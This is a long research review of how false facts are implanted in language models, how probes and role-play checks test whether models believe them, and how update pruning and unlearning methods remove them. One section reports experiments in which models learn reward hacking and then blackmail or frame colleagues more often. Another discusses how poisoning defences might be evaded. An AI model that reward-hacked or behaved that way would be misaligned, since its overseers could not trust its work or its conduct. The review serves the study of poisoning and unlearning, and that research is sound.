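Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b so that true statements get high probabilities and false statements get low ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, so the probe tests whether the activity for true and false statements lies at opposite ends of some direction.

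The standard probe learned this direction from 200 ordinary statements, each placing a real person, place or thing in the right or wrong category, such as artist or company. When the researchers applied the probe to the implanted claims after either SDF or prompting, it usually classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false, except for the most egregious claims.

Prompted models passed this test, although they often abandoned the same claims when challenged. A standard probe may therefore fail to distinguish a claim that a model holds firmly from one it accepts only temporarily. When the researchers told the models to doubt what they had learned, probe scores fell more for prompted models than for SDF-trained models, consistent with the models' answers.

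The adversarial probe is stricter because its training data includes implanted claims with their correct labels. A simplified example with only two numbers for each statement shows the difference. The first number might represent apparent truth, and the second some trace left by training on a false claim. With b = 0, the scores are:

| Statement | Activity | Standard probe, w = (4, 0) | Adversarial probe, w = (4, −8) |
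|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true | (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary false | (−1, 0) | −4 | −4 |
| Implanted true | (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Implanted false | (1, 1) | 4 | −4 |

A score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.98, and a score of −4 to 0.02. The standard probe accepts the implanted falsehood because its training never required it to use the second number in the activity. The adversarial probe has learned to use that number. If the implanted falsehood had the same activity as the true statements, (1, 0), no choice of weights could separate them.

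For the main test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which it had received no extra training. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't rely on memorised answers. The implanted true claims also kept the probe from detecting falsehoods just by recognising topics from the synthetic documents.

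The adversarial probes identified most of the false claims, including the subtle ones. They failed on all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about events shortly before it. When the researchers left the implanted true claims out of the training data, the probes identified more of those five but still often classified two of them as true.

A model may believe a claim even if a probe can detect it. The synthetic documents contained words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, perhaps because the claims were surprising. The second number in the example could therefore stand for "surprising" instead of "false". People can remember that a true fact surprised them and still believe it. The researchers broke down the probe's direction into more interpretable features. Some responded to false statements, some to how normal or conventional something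 was, and others to hypothetical situations, such as a baseball moving at nearly the speed of light. The last group suggests disbelief more strongly, since a model could be storing the claim as true in an imaginary world.

A probe's failure doesn't prove that the model believes the fact either, since a more complex classifier might succeed where a linear probe with a few dozen topics found no usable direction.

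An independent experiment with truth probes on smaller models gave mixed results. A researcher trained Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters on three false claims: the cake claim, a claim that arithmetic varies with location, and a claim about a new dwarf planet. The probability that probes gave to the implanted claim rose for every claim in both models. For the cake claim, it rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger one. But in the larger model, the average probability given to statements that should follow from the claim rose only for arithmetic, by 0.16, and fell slightly for cakes and the dwarf planet.

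This supports the finding that SDF can change how a model represents a claim, but not the finding that the change spreads widely. The measurements are also quite rough. Before training, the probe gave the arithmetic claim a probability of 0.68 in the smaller model, which seems far too high for such an absurd statement.

Training on the false claims also made ordinary true and false statements harder to tell apart. In the larger model, the gap between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue barely changed the gap, but training on mathematical reasoning, which contained no deliberate falsehoods, reduced it to 0.75. Much of the effect may therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text.

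### Plausible claims and absurd ones

The table summarises how SDF claims of each grade did in *Believe It or Not*.

| Grade | Practical tasks | Challenges | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Less often used | Some claims collapse | Detected |
| Subtle | Mostly used | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Before the cutoff | Mostly used | Mostly kept | Three of five undetected |
| After the cutoff | Mostly used | Mostly kept | All undetected |

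The last row is the weakest evidence that SDF can replace existing knowledge, because the original model often favoured these false versions without being trained on them. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so it was natural to guess that the events hadn't happened. The subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff are better evidence.

A model's stated opinion of a claim is a poor predictor of whether it will learn that claim. The researchers asked the original model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, and the ratings predicted the results much less well than the probabilities the same model gave the false answers.

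Egregious claims also needed more text. Models typically began to adopt claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The more plausible claims were well established by 10,000 documents, but egregious ones continued to benefit from more. Egregious claims also depended more on variety among the documents. For a false claim about how programmers use a certain comment in code, the score on direct questions fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones and kept the amount of training the same.

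Warnings showed a similar pattern. When every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, the model adopted the egregious claims less, but the notice had little or no effect on the other claims. The model could recognise the warnings when asked about them, but it didn't seem to use them while learning.

All this suggests that models probably remembered the KCFs in the 2024 Outlandish set, such as the one about mammals and Uranus, without coming to believe them in this sense. These KCFs are at least as absurd as most of the egregious claims, and the models were trained on far less text about each one. A 34-word KCF is about 45 tokens, so 200 rewordings add up to roughly 9,000 tokens, compared with 20 million for an SDF claim. The text also consisted only of rewordings of one short paragraph, the kind of training that taught a model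 to answer direct questions about a claim but not to use it elsewhere. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differ and each KCF made up half of its minibatch.

Priming doesn't show that the model believes the fact. Someone who believed the claim about mammals would have no reason to give 79 as mammals' running speed, as PaLM-8B did. They would expect no mammal fossils on Earth to be older than 79 million years, and might look for signs of life on Uranus. A belief should affect other answers through its meaning, but the effect on running speed seems to have come from the claim's wording.

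Sun and colleagues tested the KCFs only for recall and priming, so this remains a prediction. A researcher could check it fairly easily by asking the trained model to plan a school lesson on the origin of mammals, estimate the age of the oldest mammal fossil, and find the errors in the KCF. Until someone runs these tests, the finding that KCFs last for 10,000 steps is evidence of how long a model remembers a text, but only weak evidence of how long it would mislead anyone.

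### Could the model be playing a role?

Language models readily play characters, so a model trained with SDF might be acting as someone who thinks cakes bake at 450°F. Smith and colleagues argue that SDF doesn't avoid this problem. After training, researchers still have to work out what the model believes, using much the same methods as for any other model.

Smith and colleagues also found that the effects of some prompts are hard to tell apart from real changes in belief. When a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When a prompt put Gemini in a dramatic scene, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, it nearly always returned to its real identity after being told to stop role-playing. They suggest that the plausibility of the prompt explains the difference. If so, the effects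 of prompting may not always be as shallow as they were for the 24 claims.

*Believe It or Not* gives the best reply to the role-play objection by comparing the SDF model with the original Llama model, which was told to pretend that a claim was true. The pretending model gave the false answers to ordinary questions, but much less often when told to examine its own reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it tended to drop the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, while the SDF model kept them.

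Another experiment trained models on conversations that included an instruction to pretend, then tested them without it. The models did not adopt the claims at all. So a model can learn to act out a claim without carrying it into its normal behaviour, and SDF evidently has a different effect. A model trained with SDF could still be playing a role that it never drops, but such a role would be hard to distinguish from a belief under Dennett's definition.

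Belief is also hard to test because predicting what an agent will do requires knowing what it wants as well as what it believes. A dog that goes to an empty bowl probably wants food and believes there may be some. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, and that in a conversation it can act only by producing more words. It can contradict itself without doing anything that shows which statement it believes. They suggest studying models that act in other ways, such as by writing and running software. The smart oven task is a step in this direction, although it did not use a real oven.

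### Does the belief affect later learning?

A model that passes tests of use and robustness may have changed less deeply than it seems. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns from further training.

One study examined reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to earn a reward without doing the work. In a programming task, for example, it might end the program before any of the tests run. Earlier research found that when models learn to do this, they can also start behaving badly in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate cheating with bad character. If a model believed that reward hacking was acceptable, learning to do it shouldn't have this effect.

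Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, including in debates and when told to doubt what it had learned. Next, they used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems to teach both this model and the original to hack. They scored both on ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether they would blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

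The SDF model did worse, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs with the original model. In contrast, a prompt that called hacking acceptable during reinforcement learning kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that never learned to hack. The implanted belief changed the model's answers but didn't protect it as the prompt did.

SDF did affect later learning when the association was new. Jose and Stastny trained the model on 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it cited consequences to justify its moral judgements significantly more often. Neither the documents alone nor learning to hack without them made a meaningful difference.

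They conclude that SDF can add an association more easily than override one, which fits the poor results for claims that contradict basic knowledge. But the result comes from one model and one training task, and "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement as well as a factual claim. The documents may also have backfired by strengthening the link between hacking and bad behaviour. The model was already somewhat more likely to misbehave in one of the tests before it learned to hack.

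Nobody seems to have run a similar test with an ordinary false fact. For the cake claim, a researcher could further train an SDF model on the recipes of an invented baker who always uses 350°F, without saying whether this is normal. If the model then described the baker as using unusually low temperatures, the false claim would have shaped what it learned from the recipes. If it described the baker as conventional, it would still be relying on its old knowledge, even if it repeated the false claim when asked about cakes.

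## Can pruning the weight updates erase or contain a fabricated fact?

Update pruning discards some of the weight changes from training according to their size. In a 2024 study, Sun and colleagues kept only the largest changes, and the model could no longer recall the KCFs. In a 2025 study, they discarded the largest changes instead, and the model still remembered the new text but was much less likely to use its keyword in unrelated answers (priming).

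### Keeping only the largest changes

The 2024 method doesn't require anyone to know which training texts are false. Every 500 steps, the training program compares each weight with its value 500 steps earlier. It keeps the largest 15% of the changes in each layer, whether positive or negative, and resets all the other weights:

θₜ ← θₜ₋₅₀₀ + M ⊙ (θₜ − θₜ₋₅₀₀).

θₜ stands for the weights at step t, and M is a list with a 1 for each change to keep and a 0 for each one to discard. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

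At the end of training, the program prunes the total change since the start in the same way. Without this step, most of the weights could end up changed, because each round may keep changes to a different 15% of them. If each round kept a random 15%, about 96% of the weights would have changed at least once after 20 rounds, or 10,000 steps.

This made-up example has eight weights, and pruning keeps the two largest changes.

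| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the main task | 9 | −7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Change from the KCF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total change | 9 | −7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| After pruning | 9 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training program can access only the total, but pruning still removes everything the model learned from the KCF and keeps the two changes that matter most for the task.

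Sun and colleagues tested pruning while finetuning PaLM-8B on Alpaca, with a single KCF inserted at a constant rate. Without pruning, the model predicted the KCF's keywords almost perfectly. The researchers tried discarding different shares of the weight updates. When they discarded 85%, keyword accuracy fell to nearly zero, while performance on Alpaca was largely unaffected.

The method worked about equally well whether the KCF appeared once every 800 steps or about once every 25. The paper gives the highest rate as once every 32 steps in one place and once every 25 in another, but the 32-fold range it reports fits the second figure, since 800/25 = 32.

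### Why the KCF disappears

Sun and colleagues suggest that the memory of a KCF depends on a small number of weights and hardly interferes with the main task. To test the first claim, they pruned the weight changes from the KCF alone. The model still remembered the KCF when they discarded the smallest 90% of these changes, but it predicted none of the keywords when they discarded the largest 20%.

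The evidence given for the second part is that the weight changes from the KCF and those from Alpaca have a cosine similarity of only 0.003, compared with 0.88 between the changes from successive blocks of KCF presentations.

The weight changes from different finetuning tasks are typically close to perpendicular, according to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), so this low similarity is not special to KCFs. Perpendicular changes can still affect the same weights. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but each changes both weights.

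A low similarity also does not guarantee that pruning will remove the KCF. In the example above, the cosine similarity is exactly zero, and it would still be zero if the KCF's changes were four times as large. But the two largest entries in the total would then be 16 and −12, both from the KCF, so pruning would keep the KCF and discard most of what the model had learned about the task. The size of the KCF's changes relative to the task's is therefore at least as important as their direction.

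Sparsity, meaning changes to only a few weights, had been used against data poisoning before Sun and colleagues, who believed they were the first. The earlier work was in federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send their weight changes to a central server. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) limited the size of each device's contribution, averaged the contributions and applied only the largest of the averaged changes. They reasoned that attackers would usually need to change different weights from the honest majority. On one image dataset, this reduced the attackers' success by more than 97% and lowered test accuracy by no more than 1%.

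SparseFed's server saves the smaller changes and adds them to later rounds, so a small change that keeps recurring could eventually become large enough to apply. The 2024 method from Sun and colleagues discards them permanently, which should make it harder for changes from a rare fact to build up.

### Discarding the largest changes

In 2025, Sun and colleagues wanted the model to learn a new text without applying its keyword everywhere. They used texts from the Outlandish set and pruned the weight changes once, after 20 training steps. When they kept only the largest 15% of the changes, the model remembered the text but also showed priming. Priming fell when they kept a lower slice instead, such as the changes between the top 15% and the top 30%.

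This unexpected result led them to discard the largest changes and keep the rest, a method they call "ignore-topk". Discarding the largest 4% reduced priming only mildly, so they settled on 8%. The priming score then fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma-2B and about 50% in Llama-7B. Memorization remained largely intact, and PaLM 2 was no worse at predicting the next word in Wikipedia text.

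The paper describes the fall in priming for PaLM 2 as almost two orders of magnitude, which slightly overstates it. A 96% fall is a factor of 25, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. The effects in Gemma and Llama may be smaller partly because the 8% figure was chosen from tests on PaLM 2.

Sun and colleagues don't know why the method works, but they suggest a link with differential privacy, in which developers limit how far any one example can change a model. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* provides another possible clue. In its experiment with facts about real products, removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix raised OLMo 2 1B's accuracy on older facts from 55% to 79%, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

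The strongest part of the update therefore caused much of the harm to other knowledge. In a priming experiment, the largest changes might similarly be the ones that push the model toward "vermilion" in any sentence about colour. This is only a guess, because a direction in a weight matrix usually involves many weights, not just those that changed most.

In the OLMo experiment, however, accuracy on the new facts also fell, from 100% to 66%. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* gives another reason to doubt that one can limit the side effects of learning without reducing the learning itself. It reports that freezing part of a model reduced forgetting only to the extent that it also reduced learning, whichever weights the researchers froze.

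*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents* (2026) also suggests that large weight changes are often essential. When the researchers kept only the smallest changes from training a model as an agent, its success on the task collapsed, no matter how many of them they kept. Discarding 8% of the changes is milder, and a single keyword may need much less precise changes than a complex skill. But a model could still lose something important that a test of next-word prediction on Wikipedia wouldn't detect.

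Choosing before training which weights to change may give better results if the choice depends on the text. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes models with memory layers, which consist of many separate slots. Training updates only the slots most relevant to each new piece of knowledge. On factual questions, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than full finetuning or LoRA. Unlike pruning, which works on ordinary models, this method requires a model with memory layers.

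### Why do the two studies seem to disagree?

The table compares the five main results. "Mixed" means that the changes came from both the fabricated text and the ordinary training data.

| Study | Changes pruned | Part kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | KCF alone | Largest 10% | Remembered |
| 2024 | KCF alone | Smallest 80% | Forgotten |
| 2024 | Mixed | Largest 15% | Forgotten |
| 2025 | Mixed | Largest 15% | Remembered, with priming |
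| 2025 | Mixed | Smallest 92% | Remembered, with much less priming |

Keeping the largest 15% of mixed changes made the model forget the fact in 2024 but not in 2025, most likely because the KCF made up a larger share of the training data in 2025. In 2024, the program pruned every 500 steps, after the model had trained on 1,000 texts. At most about 20 of those texts, or 2%, were the KCF, and at the lowest rate some rounds didn't include it. In 2025, the KCF appeared in all 20 steps before pruning and made up one-eighth of the data.

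The weight changes from the KCF in 2024 may therefore have been small compared with those from Alpaca, as in the example with eight weights. In 2025, the fabricated text probably produced many of the largest changes, especially since the model saw the same words each time. The 2025 result would then resemble the 2024 test on the KCF alone, in which the largest 10% of the changes were enough to preserve the memory. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has varied the share of fabricated text while keeping everything else the same.

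Insertion rates explain the other disagreement less well. If the fabricated text produced most of the largest changes in 2025, discarding them should have damaged the memory, as it did when Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 20% of the KCF's changes in 2024. The memory may have survived in 2025 because only 8% of the changes were discarded. A model might store a fact redundantly, so that either the largest changes or most of the remaining ones are enough to recall it.

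The 2024 study used keyword accuracy and the 2025 study used the memorization score, which could also explain part of the difference. Suppose a keyword competes with one other word, and training raises its probability from 0.0001 to 0.8. If pruning then removes 30% of the gain in its raw score, the probability falls to about 0.14. The keyword now counts as forgotten under keyword accuracy, because the other word ranks first. But its memorization score has only fallen from 8,000 to about 1,400, so it is still far more likely than before training.

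The same calculation gives some reason to doubt that the 2024 method fully erased the KCFs. Sun and colleagues write that accuracy fell to near zero "as if the KCF was never inserted", but the keywords may have kept much of their gain in log-probability, as the forgotten facts did in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. Reporting the keywords' log-probabilities before training, before pruning and after pruning would show whether they did.

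A researcher could test both hypotheses in one experiment by inserting the same KCF at rates from one text in eight to one in 1,000, pruning each model in both ways, and reporting keyword accuracy and log-probability each time. If keeping the largest 15% of weight updates erased the KCF only at the lower rates, the share of fabricated text would be the main explanation.

The answer matters for defending against deliberate poisoning, because attackers can choose how often their text appears. Someone who placed 200 versions of a false claim close together might get it past the 2024 method. Panda and colleagues tested SparseFed against an attacker who adapts to the defence, but Sun and colleagues didn't test their method this way.

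Using the wrong method could make things worse. Applying ignore-topk to the example with eight weights would discard the two largest changes from the task and keep all the changes from the KCF. The 2025 method is for text that the model is supposed to learn, and it does not protect against a false claim that nobody has noticed.

### Effects that nobody has measured

Sun and colleagues tested the pruned models on keywords, priming and general performance, but not on questions about the claims. The models could therefore have kept the general idea of a KCF after the 2024 pruning, even though they lost the keywords.

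Ignore-topk could have the opposite problem. Using a fact and priming both involve applying something from the training text in other contexts, so pruning that prevents inappropriate uses of a keyword may prevent appropriate ones too. For example, a model that has learned about a new vermilion paint might complete the original sentence but fail to recommend the paint to someone who wants a red-orange wall.

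The 2024 method may also erase true facts. It treats true and false texts the same way, so a correct statement that appeared once every 800 steps could disappear as easily as a KCF. Average accuracy on Alpaca would hardly change if the model lost a few rare facts.

An experiment with a different kind of weight edit shows that this is a realistic concern. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting its training data word for word. They divided its weight matrices into components and removed those where a small change had the least effect on the loss, averaged over many texts. The model recited much less, and its logical reasoning was largely unharmed, but it became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source to consult. They edited the model's existing weights rather than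 the latest update to them, so pruning updates may do less damage.

It is also unknown how quickly a model would relearn a KCF after pruning. If it needed three presentations to relearn the claim and an untouched model needed ten, some trace of the claim must have survived. The 2024 method might do well on this test because its last round of pruning returns 85% of the weights to exactly their values before finetuning, so any trace would have to be in the other 15%. Many unlearning methods don't restore any weights exactly.

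All these pruning experiments used fairly small models from 2024 or earlier. The effect of ignore-topk on priming ranged from 50% to 96% across just three models, so it is hard to predict how well either method would work on a much larger, current model.

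## How are invented facts used to test unlearning methods?

Most unlearning methods, unlike update pruning, start with a finished model and a known forget set. The best way to judge the result is to compare it with a model that never trained on that set.

This comparison takes less compute with invented facts. Researchers add the facts by finetuning, so they can create the second model by finetuning another copy of the original model without the forget set, instead of training one from scratch.

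### The TOFU test

The most popular test of this kind is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists 31 papers that use it, compared with 17 for the next most popular benchmark. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. The test has five steps:

1. Finetune a model on all 4,000 questions and answers.
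2. Choose a forget set of 1% (two authors, 40 questions), 5% (ten authors, 200 questions) or 10% (20 authors, 400 questions). The other authors form the retain set.
3. Apply an unlearning method to the finetuned model.
4. Finetune a fresh copy of the original model on the retain set alone. This is the reference model.
5. Compare the two models on the forget set, and check what the unlearned model still knows about the other invented authors, real authors and the world.

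The main score, forget quality, is based on the truth ratio, which compares the probability of several wrong answers with that of a reworded correct one. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the distributions of the two models' truth ratios. A value near 1 means that the measured distributions barely differ, while a value below 0.05 means that the difference is probably not due to chance.

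A p-value also depends on the number of questions. For n questions, the gap needed for a p-value of 0.05 is approximately 1.36√(2/n), which is about 0.30 for the 1% forget set and 0.10 for the 10% set. An unlearned model can therefore pass on the 1% set with a gap that would make it fail on the 10% set.

A second score, model utility, measures what the model has kept. It is the harmonic mean of several measures on the retained authors, real authors and world facts, so one very low value pulls the whole score down.

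In January 2024, Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried unlearned effectively. By June, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for the 1% set. It also found that competing methods gave mostly nonsense answers on the larger sets.

Scores are now high on all three sets. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to the same finetuned copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO make the original answers less likely, and AltPO also trains the model on plausible alternatives. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the forget set. ICUL and SPUL leave the model's weights unchanged and add material to the prompt, such as examples with wrong answers.

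| Method | Forget quality, 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

The four methods that change the weights scored 0.48 to 0.53 on model utility, compared with about 0.45 for ICUL and 0.23 for SPUL. By these standards, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO have nearly solved the test.

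However, Gupta and colleagues could still get many of the answers out of the unlearned models. They had another language model rephrase each question in the 1% forget set, trying again when an attempt failed. A judge scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed. On average, 73% to 84% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning.

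These rates probably overstate how much the models still knew. The judge counted a response as a leak if it scored above 0.2 out of 1. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand. The judge had counted seven of them as leaks, but two of those seven were wrong answers. Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In the main example, the leaked fact is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

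Other responses can't be guesses. One repeated a full sentence from the training data about how an author's parents had influenced his style. At least some of the facts had therefore survived, but it is impossible to say how many, because the study gives no success rate for a model that was never taught about the authors.

### Single facts and several languages

In TOFU, the model must always forget everything about an author, but a real person might want a company to remove their home address and keep their list of films. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of request. It has 1,000 invented actors and film directors, 200 in each of five languages (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish). Each person has 20 facts, including a birthplace, an award and a phone number, with one question per fact.

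Savelli and colleagues tested two small Llama models. The table shows how closely the models' answers to forget-set questions matched the correct wording, on a scale from 0 to 100. The target is the reference model's score, which is well above zero because even a wrong answer repeats much of the question, as in "Monica Hughes was born on".

| Model | Whole people, 1B | Single facts, 1B | Whole people, 3B | Single facts, 3B |
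|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.5 | 79.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 |
| Reference | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Gradient difference | 63.8 | 77.2 | 40.4 | 39.2 |
| KL minimisation | 38.1 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 40.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1 | 65.4 | 32.4 | 39.5 |

Gradient difference and KL minimisation both raise the loss on the forget set. Gradient difference also trains the model on the retain set, while KL minimisation keeps the model's predictions on that set close to the original ones. Preference optimisation trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

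In the one-billion-parameter model, single facts were much harder to remove than everything about a person. KL minimisation closed 82% of the gap to the reference model for whole people, but only 31% for single facts. In the larger model, gradient difference and KL minimisation each removed single facts about as well as whole people, but that model had learned the facts less well, so there was less to remove. The larger model's single-fact result for preference optimisation may be a copying error, because four of the five quality scores in that row are identical to those for ordinary finetuning on the retain set.

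The score of 0.1 shows a problem with teaching a model to refuse. When asked for Monica Hughes's date of birth, the reference model confidently gave a wrong date, while the model trained to refuse replied, "I'm not well-versed in that subject." A model that had never trained on her biography would answer questions about her as it does for any other unknown actor, so the refusal reveals that someone removed this information.

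FAME covers five languages, but its main results combine them. Each actor appears in only one language, so FAME can't show whether a fact removed in English is still available in French unless someone translates the questions. Gupta and colleagues translated TOFU's questions into seven other languages and counted only 3% of the responses as leaks. But they asked the translated questions without the repeated rephrasing that had worked so well in English.

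### Bringing the original answer back

When a model unlearns an invented actor's date of birth, a wrong guess counts as success because the model had no earlier answer. A KCF, however, replaces an answer the model already had. Suppose a model has learned that mammals came from Uranus, and after unlearning it says "Mars" or refuses to answer. It has lost the false claim, but it has not recovered the answer "Earth", which a model that had never seen the KCF would give.

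In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning restores a model's original answers. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela's place of birth, and Llama-3 8B gave the correct answer for 65.8% of the facts. They then used GPT-4 to write 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person, and trained the Llama model on the passages. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. In some versions, the passages also included true facts about unrelated subjects.

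Finally, they applied three unlearning methods, which had access to the false passages but not to the correct answers. One was gradient ascent. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from what they were before unlearning. NPO makes the passages less likely, as gradient ascent does, but its loss for each token is

(2/β) ln(1 + r^β),

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a constant. The strength of the resulting push on the token's log-probability is

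w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

At the start, r and w are both 1, and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. If β is 1, w falls to 0.18 when the token is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Gradient ascent keeps the weight at 1, so it can damage the model much more after the false answer is gone.

The table shows accuracy on the original facts.

| True facts added to each passage | After training on false facts | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
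|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 49.3% | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 50.7% | 42.2% | 45.2% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 35.3% | 42.0% | 63.4% |

NPO restored accuracy almost to its earlier level of 65.8% without access to the correct answers. Training on false facts had evidently hidden most of the original answers instead of erasing them. Adding true facts made the false ones more harmful, perhaps because the passages became longer and more varied.

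Rezaei and colleagues also looked at the facts that the model had known before the false training and got wrong afterward. These are the results for passages with four added facts:

| Method | Original answer restored | New wrong answer | False answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

Gradient ascent removed the false answer in about 88% of cases, so it would look successful in a test that only checked for that answer. In most of those cases, the model gave a different wrong answer. Gradient ascent also spoiled 32% of the answers that were still correct after training on the false facts, compared with 4% for NPO.

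The model usually recovered people's citizenship and languages, which it had known well, but not their awards or causes of death. This is encouraging for KCFs, since a model's knowledge that mammals come from Earth should be very secure.

The experiment favoured unlearning in other ways, though. All the false training went into a small set of added weights (LoRA), and the unlearning methods changed a matching set. Deleting the added weights would have restored the model perfectly. Rezaei and colleagues also chose the methods' settings using the correct answers to a tenth of the facts, which someone cleaning up real misinformation might not have. The false passages also made the model worse at similar questions about people they never mentioned. Much of the harm may therefore have been a general shift toward wrong answers, which is probably easier to reverse than hundreds of separate false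 memories.

In a harder version, none of the methods worked. The researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five famous people, so "John" might become "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and after unlearning it was between 28.4% and 32.4%. This kind of contamination doesn't give the model one consistent false answer that an unlearning method could suppress.

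### Removed or only hidden?

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost it or may only have stopped saying it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking whether the weights still depend on the answer. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, removal is complete when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

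The left side is the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after perfect unlearning would not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They applied an unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them (628 facts) and tested it on the other 157. Learning one of these facts, such as a stranger's year of birth, doesn't help the model work out another, so if retraining improves its answers about the 157 facts, those answers must still have been in the weights.

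They used three sets of facts from pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, academic exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. The fourth set paired random names with random years of birth, which they first taught to the model by finetuning. All the questions were multiple choice. The main measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

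For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested (RMU, gradient difference, and training on random wrong answers). For dates of events, accuracy recovered even after RMU was applied so strongly that it ruined the model's other knowledge. For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was also high with RMU, but below 35% with the other two methods.

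A recovery rate of 35% may mean that none of the knowledge survived unlearning. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, and a model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a method that erased them completely would still have a recovery rate of about 31%. Guessing also inflates the figure for pretrained facts. If a model's accuracy were 60% originally and 53% after unlearning and retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but only about 80% of the knowledge above guessing would remain.

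The first version of the study reported the opposite result for birthdays: retraining recovered the answers. In that version's data, a few names appeared twice with different years of birth. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the data, and most of the information could no longer be recovered with those two methods. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. Because the result changed so easily and they tested only one set of invented birthdays, it needs repeating with other invented facts.

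Although the test failed to recover those birthdays, it can detect hidden invented facts. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

### Are finetuned facts easier to remove?

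The birthday results suggest that facts added by finetuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, tests with invented facts make unlearning methods look better than they are. Nine of the 14 benchmarks compared in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* add the knowledge by finetuning. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, avoids this problem by testing the removal of knowledge about celebrities that the model already had.

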